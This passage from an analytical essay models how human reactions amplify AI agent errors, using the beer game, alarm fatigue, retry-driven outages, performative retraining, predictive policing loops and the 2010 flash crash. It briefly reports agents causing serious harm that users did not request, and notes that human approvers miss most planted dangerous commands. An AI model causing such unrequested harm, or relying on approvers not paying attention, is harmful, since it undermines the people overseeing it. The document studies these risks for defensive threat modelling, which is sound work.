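Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, and an order takes several weeks to arrive. They pay $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe. Only the retailer sees what the public buys. Demand is four cases a week until week 5, when it rises to eight and stays there.

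Players needed to raise their orders permanently to eight cases, going above that only temporarily to rebuild their stocks and the supply on its way to them. Instead, they ordered more and more as stocks ran down. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average, and factories' orders peaked in week 20 at 32 cases. Demand had risen by four cases, but factories' orders rose by 28, seven times as much. Then the beer arrived, stocks overshot and orders collapsed. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simulated team with the same limited information.

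Sterman found that a simple rule accounted for about 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

An order can't fall below zero. The supply line is the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. α is the share of the shortfall the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. The simulated team did best when β was 1, meaning it counted all the beer on its way. Real players averaged 0.34, so they behaved as if about two thirds of the beer on its way did not exist.

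Suppose a shopkeeper is eight cases short, must wait four weeks for a delivery, and tries to close the whole gap every week, so that α is 1. In the first week she orders eight cases beyond what she needs to cover normal sales, which is exactly right. In the second week she counts only a third of those eight as on the way, so she orders five more. She adds about three and a half in the third week and two in the fourth. By the time the first delivery comes, she has ordered about 19 extra cases to fill a gap of eight.

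Most players blamed the swings on events outside their control, although customer demand had changed only once. London's ambulance managers made the same mistake in 1992 when they blamed the repeat calls on a busy day. People who make this mistake see no reason to change the behavior that causes the problem.

Better information about demand doesn't prevent this. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the other usual business reasons for the swings, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain. Practice helps more. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly when they played repeatedly, contrary to the idea that people can't learn such systems. Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because players' handwritten records contained errors in the rest, so the teams he analysed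 may have been the more careful ones.

The same thing could happen around an AI agent whenever a correction takes time. If the clinic's agent orders too few vaccines, a nurse may order extra on Monday and again on Wednesday because the shelf is still empty. When building the threat model, it is useful to ask whether the people correcting an error can see the corrections already under way, including each other's. The London callers who rang twice couldn't see that an ambulance was coming. Beer game players had their earlier orders on a sheet in front of them and still undercounted them, so displaying pending corrections may not be enough.

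### Panic ordering, by people and by AI agents

Fear of a shortage can make people over-correct before anything has run out. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier version of the beer game in which the factory's capacity dropped at random. Some players over-reacted, and orders varied most at the retailer's end.

Joo and colleagues tested whether AI agents do better. They put agents based on large language models in charge of a four-company supply chain that imported goods through a port. A warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port, and four days later an update changed the figure to 70% or 30%. A three-day closure would leave the importer about 12 units short, so a sensible buffer at 50% was half that, or six. The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed that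 rule. Most also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port didn't supply directly. The warning raised average costs for all four models, but the rise was statistically significant for only two, and the test covered just ten patterns of demand.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. In the standard beer game, their best arrangement of agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But identical games could end very differently, because one odd order early on disrupted every company further up the chain. Giving each agent a fixed budget was especially effective at stopping panic orders.

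Over-correction can therefore still happen when another agent reacts in place of a person. Using an agent may improve the average outcome but still leave a few very bad ones. A spending cap is a simple safeguard whether the buyer is a person or an agent, because it works without anyone having to predict which buyers will over-correct.

### Giving up on a system after seeing it err

The same person can show both over-reliance and withdrawal. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments that paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants had to tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, often themselves. They forgave human errors more readily than the model's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen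 it do better than the human.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The label-swapping experiment by Glickman and Sharot suggests the same. These findings are consistent with the earlier results if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. In that case, an analyst can expect people to rely too much on an agent while its errors stay hidden, then lose trust sharply when one becomes public. The clinic's apology text revealed four errors to people who would never have encountered them.

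How people withdraw also depends on their alternatives. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people were much more willing to keep using an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that letting users make small changes to an agent's work may keep them from abandoning the agent altogether, though their changes can make the work worse.

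False alarms wear down trust more slowly. Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention after many alerts that needed no action. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding computer task and sounded alarms that were genuine a quarter, half or three quarters of the time. Most students responded to about the same proportion of alarms as were genuine. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it guarantees that they miss some real emergencies.

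Alarm fatigue and automatic approval both arise when people face a stream of signals, very few of which matter. Their response depends on which action the system makes easiest. The easiest response to an alarm is to carry on with other work, so people ignore the warning, whereas the easiest response to a permission prompt is to click "yes", so the agent goes ahead. Before predicting either response, an analyst should find out what happens if the person gives the signal no thought.

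### Trained staff and real stakes

Most of these participants were students or paid volunteers with little to lose. Would a radiologist or a nurse behave differently?

Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were doing their normal task, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

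Professional experience can also lead people to rely too little on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital, where about 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward called for no action. As expected, nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours, even though they were trained and responsible for sick children. The study was observational, so a hectic shift may have caused some of the delay.

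Managers seem to do no better than students in the beer game. Sterman's players included senior executives, and Long and colleagues cite several studies in which managers and students performed similarly. On the job, purchasing managers have years of practice, as well as advantages that players lack, such as a telephone.

Field data on approvals also agree with the laboratory results, but less closely. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People do take some account of the stakes, since 31% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

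The direction of these effects therefore carries over fairly well to trained staff, but their size does not. A threat modeller can use the experiments to decide which reactions belong in the entry and roughly where to start. If a safeguard works only when staff catch half of an agent's errors, laboratory figures are not reliable enough, and the organisation has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

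| Response | Trigger | Measured size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: learning a bias | Consistent errors from a source people believe is an AI | Glickman and Sharot saw "sad" judgements rise from 50% to 61% | High that it happens; low on its size at work and how long it lasts |
| Over-reliance: approving requests | Many routine requests that are hard to judge | Anthropic found that testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% after fifty prompts | High that people miss most of them; moderate on the figure |
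| Over-correction | A delayed effect and uncounted earlier corrections | Sterman saw a rise of 4 cases in demand become a rise of 28 at the factory | High on direction; the size belongs to the game |
| Withdrawal from advice | Seeing the system make a mistake | Dietvorst and colleagues found that people chose a better forecaster less often | Moderate; much weaker if people can adjust the output |
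| Withdrawal from alarms | Mostly false alerts | Students responded at about the rate at which alarms were true; nurses responded more slowly | High on direction; moderate on size |
| Workaround | The agent obstructs a result that staff answer for | No comparable laboratory figure | Depends on evidence from the workplace |
| Gaming | A stake in the output and some control over the input | No comparable laboratory figure | Depends on evidence from the platform or workplace |

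## Calculating how far reactions enlarge an error

Once an analyst has predicted how people will react, they can calculate how much those reactions could add to the harm. The calculation uses the size of the initial error and the loop gain, which is the amount of new error that one unit of error produces after one trip round a feedback loop. The arithmetic is easy, but the gain is hard to know because it depends on behaviour that changes with the circumstances.

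### Adding up the trips round a loop

Suppose that each double booking at the clinic leads the receptionists to move two appointments to their paper list, and that the agent, which can't read the list, books other patients into a quarter of those slots. Each double booking then causes an average of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 more, which is the gain. The four initial double bookings cause two more, those two cause one more, and the series 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to eight.

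In general, for an initial error e and a gain g:

total = e + ge + g²e + g³e + … = e / (1 − g)

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so total = e + g × total, which rearranges to total = e / (1 − g). This formula works only when g is below 1.

| Loop gain | Total, for an initial error of 1 | Total if the agent makes half as many errors | Total if the gain falls by 0.1 | Trips to reach 90% of the total |
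|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 6.67 | 44 |

At low gain, the best way to reduce the total is to improve the agent. At a gain of 0.9, a small change in people's behaviour reduces the total as much as halving the agent's error rate, and at 0.95 it reduces it more. The total is also very uncertain at high gains. If an analyst can only narrow the gain to between 0.85 and 0.95, the total could be 7 to 20 times the initial error.

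A short pilot can miss most of this growth. With a gain of 0.9, it takes 21 trips to reach 90% of the total. That is 21 minutes if each trip takes a minute, but almost two years if each trip depends on a monthly retraining.

The formula also covers an agent that keeps making the same mistake. After a single mistake, e/(1 − g) is the sum of all the errors that follow, with fewer new ones on each trip. If the agent repeats the mistake on every trip, the error climbs to e/(1 − g) and stays there until someone fixes the agent.

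The gains of loops that feed the same error add together, so the loops need a joint calculation. If the paper list has a gain of 0.5 and the jammed telephone line has a gain of 0.3, calculating them separately gives totals of 2 and 1.4 times the initial error. Their combined gain is 0.8, which gives a total of 5 times the initial error. The gain of a single loop is the product of its steps' gains, so removing any step breaks the loop. If the agent could read the paper list, that loop's gain would be zero.

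### Gains of 1 or more

At a gain of exactly 1, each trip adds as much new error as the one before, so the total keeps rising. At 1.2, the error added per trip doubles about every four trips, and the formula gives a meaningless total of minus five times the initial error.

In practice, growth stops when something runs out, which engineers call saturation. For example, the clinic has only so many appointments to double-book. For a loop with a gain above 1, the analyst should therefore focus more on estimating the ceiling and how soon the error would reach it than on the exact gain.

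Gain can also change as the error grows. Receptionists who have seen ten clashes probably move more appointments to paper than those who have seen one, so a gain measured during a small incident may be too low for a large one.

### Corrections based on old information

Reactions that reduce an error have a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, the total error is two thirds of the initial error. But a sensible correction can cause a new problem if it is delayed.

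Suppose the clinic's agent has been booking eight too many patients a day. Each evening a manager lowers the agent's daily limit by the surplus in her latest report. If the report is up to date, she solves the problem in one evening. If it is a day old, the second evening's report still shows eight surplus patients, so she cuts the limit again, and the next day eight slots are empty. The daily surplus runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0 and keeps swinging between 8 and −8.

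If she corrects half of the reported surplus each time, the sequence is 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, and the swings soon die out. If her report is two days old and she corrects the full amount, the sequence is 8, 0, −8, −16, −16, −8, 8, 24, and the swings grow. With two-day-old reports, the swings fade only if she corrects less than about 62% of the surplus. Corrections need to be smaller when information is older, which is also why Sterman's beer-game players did badly when they reacted to every shortage.

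### A call centre that stays overloaded

So far the gain has been a fixed number, but in a queue it rises as the queue gets longer, which can trap a system in a bad state.

A hypothetical call centre can handle 100 calls an hour and normally receives 80 new ones. Every caller who faces a long delay rings back once, and staff must handle both calls. If p is the share of new callers who face a long delay, the load is 80 × (1 + p) calls an hour.

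- With 10% delayed, the load is 88 calls an hour, and staff can cope.
- With 25% delayed, the load is 100, the most they can handle.
- With everyone delayed, the load is 160.

Suppose an AI agent sends out wrong bills, and for a few hours the centre receives 140 new calls an hour. A queue forms, and soon everyone faces a delay. The company corrects the bills, and new calls return to 80 an hour. But everyone who rings still has to wait and rings again, so the load is 160 calls an hour and the queue keeps growing by 60 an hour, even though the bills are now right.

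The same 80 new calls an hour can therefore go with a quiet day or a lasting failure, depending on what happened earlier. To escape, the company has to do more than undo the original fault:

- New calls could fall below 50 an hour, because twice 50 is the capacity.
- Capacity could rise above 160 until the queue clears.
- Staff could deal with repeat calls faster. If each took less than a quarter of the usual time, the load would drop below capacity.

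If callers keep ringing until they get through without a delay, p acts as a loop gain and the load is 80/(1 − p). The limit then falls from 25% delayed to 20%. The London ambulance callers of 1992 rang again for the same reason, but nobody recorded the proportions needed to calculate their gain.

Ding, Remerova and colleagues (2013), in *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects*, modelled callers who hang up while waiting and try again later, and callers who speak to someone but ring again afterwards. If a share q of answered callers rings again, the workload rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q), which is the same as the loop-gain formula. An AI agent that answers calls and leaves one caller in five needing to ring back would add 25% to the work. The model assumes that the chance of ringing again doesn't depend on how long someone waited. That may be good enough for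 planning ordinary shifts, but it leaves out the change in behaviour that traps the invented call centre.

### What computer outages add

Engineers have studied this problem in detail because computers also retry when a reply is late. They call it a metastable failure because it continues after its trigger is gone.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. A spike of 20 requests a second lasted 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the spike ended, the queue was still full of requests and retries. When they limited new requests to 8 a second after the spike, the server recovered quickly.

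Spare capacity doesn't always prevent this. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a simulated server ran at half its capacity, but each client could resend an unanswered request five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server stayed stuck for the remaining half-hour. With room for only 35 requests in the queue instead of 150, the server recovered. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to clear, while a full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds, less than the five seconds clients waited before resending.

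A call centre could try the same thing by giving new callers an engaged tone once the queue reaches a certain length. Whether this helps depends on how soon they ring again, and some may redial at once.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 real outages of this kind at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers often had to cut the load before the system could recover. A temporary loss of capacity can also trigger such an outage. In one of the paper's examples, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 700 when interference cuts its capacity to 600. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the server is still overloaded when its full capacity returns. An AI agent could have a similar effect by distracting the staff who answer the phones, even if it never caused an extra call.

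Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace such failures to parts that would each recover well on their own but disturb one another when connected. In their retry example, the server wastes effort on repeats of requests it has already served. Lengthening the gap after each retry solves the problem, and serving original requests before repeats solves it without the extra waiting. They also describe a failure at a large gaming company where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, a loop that an analyst looking only for overload could miss.

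Putting new callers first would be risky on an emergency line, where someone may ring again because a patient has got worse. People also differ from software in when they retry and give up. The computer results are therefore good evidence that a brief shock can cause a lasting overload, but not good evidence of how large or long the shock would have to be with human callers.

### Retraining a model on people's reactions

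Slower loops run through training data. A bank's model may predict that an applicant will probably default on a loan, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If she does default, her record becomes training data for the next version of the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They asked when repeated retraining settles down instead of chasing its own effects. The answer depends on three quantities:

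- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. It is high if a small change in the scoring rule prompts many applicants to open or close credit lines.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how abruptly the slope of the model's error score can change when the model or the data change slightly. A lower β means gentler changes.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the error score rises on either side of the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. In a steep bowl, a small change in the data hardly moves the lowest point. In a nearly flat one, the lowest point can move a long way.

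Perdomo and colleagues proved that when two versions of a model are each retrained on the data that their own predictions bring about, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. The loop gain is therefore at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.1, β is 3 and γ is 0.5, the limit is 0.6, so two versions that start 10 units apart are at most 6 apart after one round and 3.6 after two. When the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same stable point.

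Without that condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A clinic's published forecasts could alternate in the same way if a "busy" forecast kept everyone away one week and a "quiet" forecast brought them all back the next.

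Meeting the condition guarantees that retraining will settle, but retraining can also settle without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. A gradual form of retraining settled at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities tested was low enough for its guarantee to apply. It did not settle at high sensitivities. The loan records were real but the applicants' reactions were simulated, so the experiment tests the mathematics and provides little evidence about how borrowers behave.

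A stable model can still cause harm. The bank's model might settle at the point where it correctly predicts defaults that its own interest rates help to cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on these effects, gives two medical examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment and so make the prediction come true. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, extra care may prevent the return, which makes the prediction look wrong even though it helped the patient. The first model would score higher on accuracy, even though its prediction led to harm.

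#### Strong feedback and lasting signals

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee covers only weak reactions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what happens when people's reactions are strong but the outcome also depends on something that the model doesn't affect. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the model's prediction:

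watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time

Here β is the loop gain, not the smoothness in the earlier theorem. If β is between 0 and 1, repeated retraining settles at α/(1 − β) × quality. Suppose quality has a weight of α = 0.1 and the prediction has a weight of β = 0.9. The predictions eventually equal quality, because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. But an error in the first model shrinks by only 10% a round, so 35% of it remains after ten rounds. A platform could mislead its viewers and video makers for a long time before the error fades.

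If β is above 1, repeated ordinary retraining makes the predictions diverge. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can fix this. A penalty of δ divides the gain by 1 + δ, so a gain of 3 with a penalty of 6 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. The penalized predictions are the wrong size but still rank the videos correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which video to show first, but not for deciding how large a loan someone can afford. The ranking can also be wrong if people react more strongly to some predictions than to others, for example because some videos gain more from a prominent position.

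Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10% of every new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from human text shrinks by 10% with each round of training. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so real models may do worse.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

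People can amplify an error just by looking where a system sends them. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where officers should patrol, and the officers add the crimes they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop mathematically as draws of coloured balls from an urn.

Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area its colour stands for. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. Nobody records crimes in the other area that day.

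Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, and patrols are assigned in proportion to each area's share of past crime records. A fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B. When the two areas have equal numbers of records, B supplies 52.4% of the new ones. When B has 90% of the records, it supplies 90.8% of the new ones. B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of old ones, so in the long run all the patrols go to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the starting records and early luck, and the records never show that the rates are equal.

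In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the runaway is very slow. Leaving chance aside, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need hundreds of billions of balls before B got 90% of the patrols. The runaway is much faster if the crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and letting 1% of records expire each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, whose fair share was 57%.

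Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because people can call the police from either area. If reports and patrol findings carry equal weight, and the crime rates are 10% and 20%, the higher-crime area ends up with 73% of patrols instead of the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to crimes found in places that officers visit often. Suppose area A gets 90% of patrols and area B gets 10%, but crime is equally common in both. Officers will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. If the system keeps only 10% of A's findings and 90% of B's, each area contributes 0.9 crimes on average. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols in this model, so they don't need this correction. The correction filters the input data, so a police force could apply it without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial product, the corrected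 predictions were still noisy but centered around the right split.

The correction depends on officers finding crime, and residents reporting it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, and the correction might fail if it is. The correction also can't recover information about a place that nobody visits.

The same loop could arise with an AI agent that chooses insurance claims for staff to examine for fraud and then learns from what they find. The agent's owner would need to record how often staff examined each type of claim as well as how much fraud they found.

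### Estimating gain from records

An analyst can sometimes estimate gain from a system's past behaviour. Hardt's method compares how far two successive retrainings move a prediction. If the first moves it by 10 points and the second by 6, the gain is 0.6, and the prediction will end up 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points from where it started. Hardt notes that the method stops working when the environment is changing for other reasons. For example, if something unrelated adds 3 points to the second move, the gain appears to be 0.9 and the estimated total change rises to 100 points.

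For events such as calls, complaints or trades, researchers often estimate a branching ratio, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. They usually use a Hawkes process, a model in which events arrive at a background rate and each one temporarily makes more events likely, like an earthquake and its aftershocks. If the branching ratio is n, each background event eventually triggers n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) others. Including the original event, the total is 1/(1 − n), as in the loop-gain formula. When the background rate is constant, n is also the fraction of all events that other events triggered.

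Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this model to price changes in a US share-index future, a contract on the future value of a group of shares. They estimated that outside information caused 70% of the changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007. These estimates imply that the branching ratio rose from 0.3 to over 0.7, and that the total effect of one outside event rose from 1.4 price changes to more than 3.3.

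Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate the branching ratio n using only the mean and variance of event counts over long periods. In a Hawkes process, the variance divided by the mean approaches 1/(1 − n)² as the periods get longer. If complaints average 20 a week with a variance of 80, the variance is 4 times the mean, so n is 0.5. Hardiman and Bouchaud caution that conclusions about a real market hold only if the Hawkes process describes it exactly.

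All these estimates can make a shared cause look like a chain reaction. On the clinic's bad Tuesday, sixty patients rang because they had all received the same text, not because other patients had rung. Fitting a model with a steady background rate to that burst of calls would wrongly suggest that each call triggered others. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) identifies a milder form of this problem in financial data, where the ordinary daily rhythm of trading causes large errors that are very difficult to remove.

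Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, show how large the error can be. On 28 April 2016 the price of a Japanese share-index future fell sharply after the Bank of Japan disappointed traders by leaving its policy unchanged. Models that let the background rate change only slowly gave a branching ratio of 0.91 or 0.87 for that day. A model that let the rate jump with the news gave 0.48 and fitted the data far better. A ratio of 0.91 implies that reactions multiplied the original disturbance by about 11, while 0.48 implies a factor of about 2. On a quiet day that February, the three estimates were closer together, at 0.62, 0.49 and 0.46.

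An incident with an AI agent is likely to resemble the Bank of Japan day, because one faulty output can reach thousands of people at once. Separate counts of first contacts and repeats, which London lacked in 1992, help separate the causes. A jump in first contacts points to the original fault or an outside event, while a later rise in repeats points to the loop. Staff can also ask callers why they rang. Without these details, the analyst can report the gain as a range, calculated with and without a sudden outside shock. A randomised comparison gives stronger evidence, because an outside shock should affect both groups alike.

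## Checking for fast reactions: flash crashes and false alerts

A feedback loop is fast if people and machines can complete it several times before anyone can correct the original error. An analyst therefore has to compare the time one cycle takes with the time needed to notice the error, decide what to do and get the correction to everyone who is reacting.

Suppose a correction takes 20 minutes and the loop gain is 0.8, which would eventually make the total error five times the initial error. If each trip around the loop takes a day, the correction arrives before the first trip is over and the error doesn't grow. If each trip takes a minute, the total reaches 4.95 times the initial error before the correction arrives. With one-minute trips and a gain of 1.2, it would reach about 225 times the initial error, unless something ran out first.

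Loops are usually fast because a shared signal sets off many similar responses at once. If the clinic's sixty patients had rung over a month instead of on one Tuesday, the receptionists would have had time to find out what was wrong and send a second text.

The best-documented fast loop is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but their speed and their effect on the people around them are still instructive.

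### Selling 75,000 contracts without looking at the price

Staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

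On 6 May the company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when it used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

| Eastern time | What machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program started selling | Staff at the fund had chosen a program that ignored price |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders' programs sold about 2,000 contracts; the E-mini fell about 3% | Other traders and investors sold too |
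| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts; the E-mini fell another 1.7% | Probably very little in 14 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds | Exchange staff had set the rule in advance |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' share-trading systems paused themselves | Staff decided whether to resume, and many stayed out |
| By about 3:00 | Most share prices had recovered | Staff had checked their data and returned |
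| After the close | | Exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades |

The program's rule treated a busy market as one with plenty of buyers. This is often true, but much of the activity that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms that trade very rapidly by computer and seldom hold much for long. They probably bought the program's first contracts, and soon they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they made 27,000 trades but ended up with only about 200 more contracts than before. All this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

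If buyers resell each of the program's contracts k times within a minute, each contract sold adds 1 + k to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts the next minute. That number is the loop's gain. It is 0.45 with four resales and reaches 1 only when each contract changes hands about eleven times. Nobody measured how many resales the program's contracts caused, so the real gain is unknown. The loop could do damage with a gain well below 1, because other traders were also selling in response to the falling price, which added to the total gain.

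The usual indicators gave little warning of the May 6 flash crash. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reports that standing orders to buy E-minis close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow. But total buy orders, including those further from the current price, fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 five minutes later. Someone monitoring an AI agent could make the same mistake by tracking how many tasks it completes but not how much spare capacity is left to fix the bad ones.

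### Five seconds without trading

The exchange's halt was automatic. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) explains that it is designed to stop a cascade in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger more standing orders to sell. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The market then reopened with an auction. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini reopened at about 1,056.5 points and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

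According to the joint report, the halt relieved some of the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one event whether the price was about to recover anyway.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt. After the halt, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The market could therefore absorb sales at that rate once other traders were willing to buy. This is the strongest evidence in the timeline that reactions to the program caused much of the damage. A threat model that recorded only "program sells too fast" would have omitted those reactions.

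### The decision to stay out

Trading in individual shares broke down just as the E-mini began to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their own systems to pause trading when prices moved too far. The pauses were meant to give people time to assess the situation, and the decisions those people then made were the second-order human response.

Staff worried that the prices on their screens might be wrong, or that the prices were right and their firm was close to its limit on losses. They also worried that their computers might fail under the volume of orders, and that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding only one half of a deal. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't heard about it yet. Some firms responded by offering worse prices or trading less, and a significant number withdrew completely.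 Others switched to manual trading, but with almost ten times the usual volume they could follow only some of the shares.

Each decision was sensible for the firm that made it, but every withdrawal left fewer buyers. The next sell order then moved the price further, which could trigger another firm's pause and alarm its staff. Berman gives the example of Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% on the day, then 36% a minute later, and within five minutes had risen again by more than 25%. He found it telling that nobody in the market would spend $25 million on shares in a household name at a 23% discount.

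Some shares had no serious buyers left. Firms with a duty to quote prices at all times could meet it with a token offer to buy at a price such as one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to sell at any available price were now filled at those offers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier. Many came from ordinary investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell below a set level. An investor might have given that instruction months before, and a machine carried it out after the price had collapsed.

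The evidence for the firms' motives comes from interviews weeks later, and people may have made their decisions sound more prudent than they were. Still, Berman says the investigators expected to hear about technical faults and trading rules, but repeatedly heard that people had lost confidence in what they were seeing. I find that reassuring, because the interviewees weren't confirming what the interviewers already believed.

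Pausing therefore worked well for the E-mini, because the futures exchange stopped and restarted everyone together. It worked badly for shares, where trading firms stopped at different moments and left the rest to trade in a thinner market. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd stands, half sits, and nobody has a clear view. Regulators responded with pauses that applied to a share across all US markets. An organisation that tells staff to "stop using the AI agent if anything looks wrong" should work out what happens to the others if only half the staff stop.

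### High-frequency traders and a manipulator

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before, using confidential records that identified each account. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders and around 190 as slower "market makers", which also bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings. They measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price.

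When prices collapsed, the market makers' trading pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. The high-frequency traders held at most about 4,000 contracts and the market makers about 1,500, both small compared with the fund's 75,000.

The finding doesn't show that the high-frequency traders were harmless. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, and their selling coincided with further large falls. On a calm day, buying a few thousand contracts and quickly reselling them helps buyers and sellers who arrive at different times. On 6 May, the same practice passed the selling on to a market with few buyers left. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim to show causation, since prices and holdings affect each other. Berman seems about right to me that these firms didn't start the wave of selling but joined it as prices fell.

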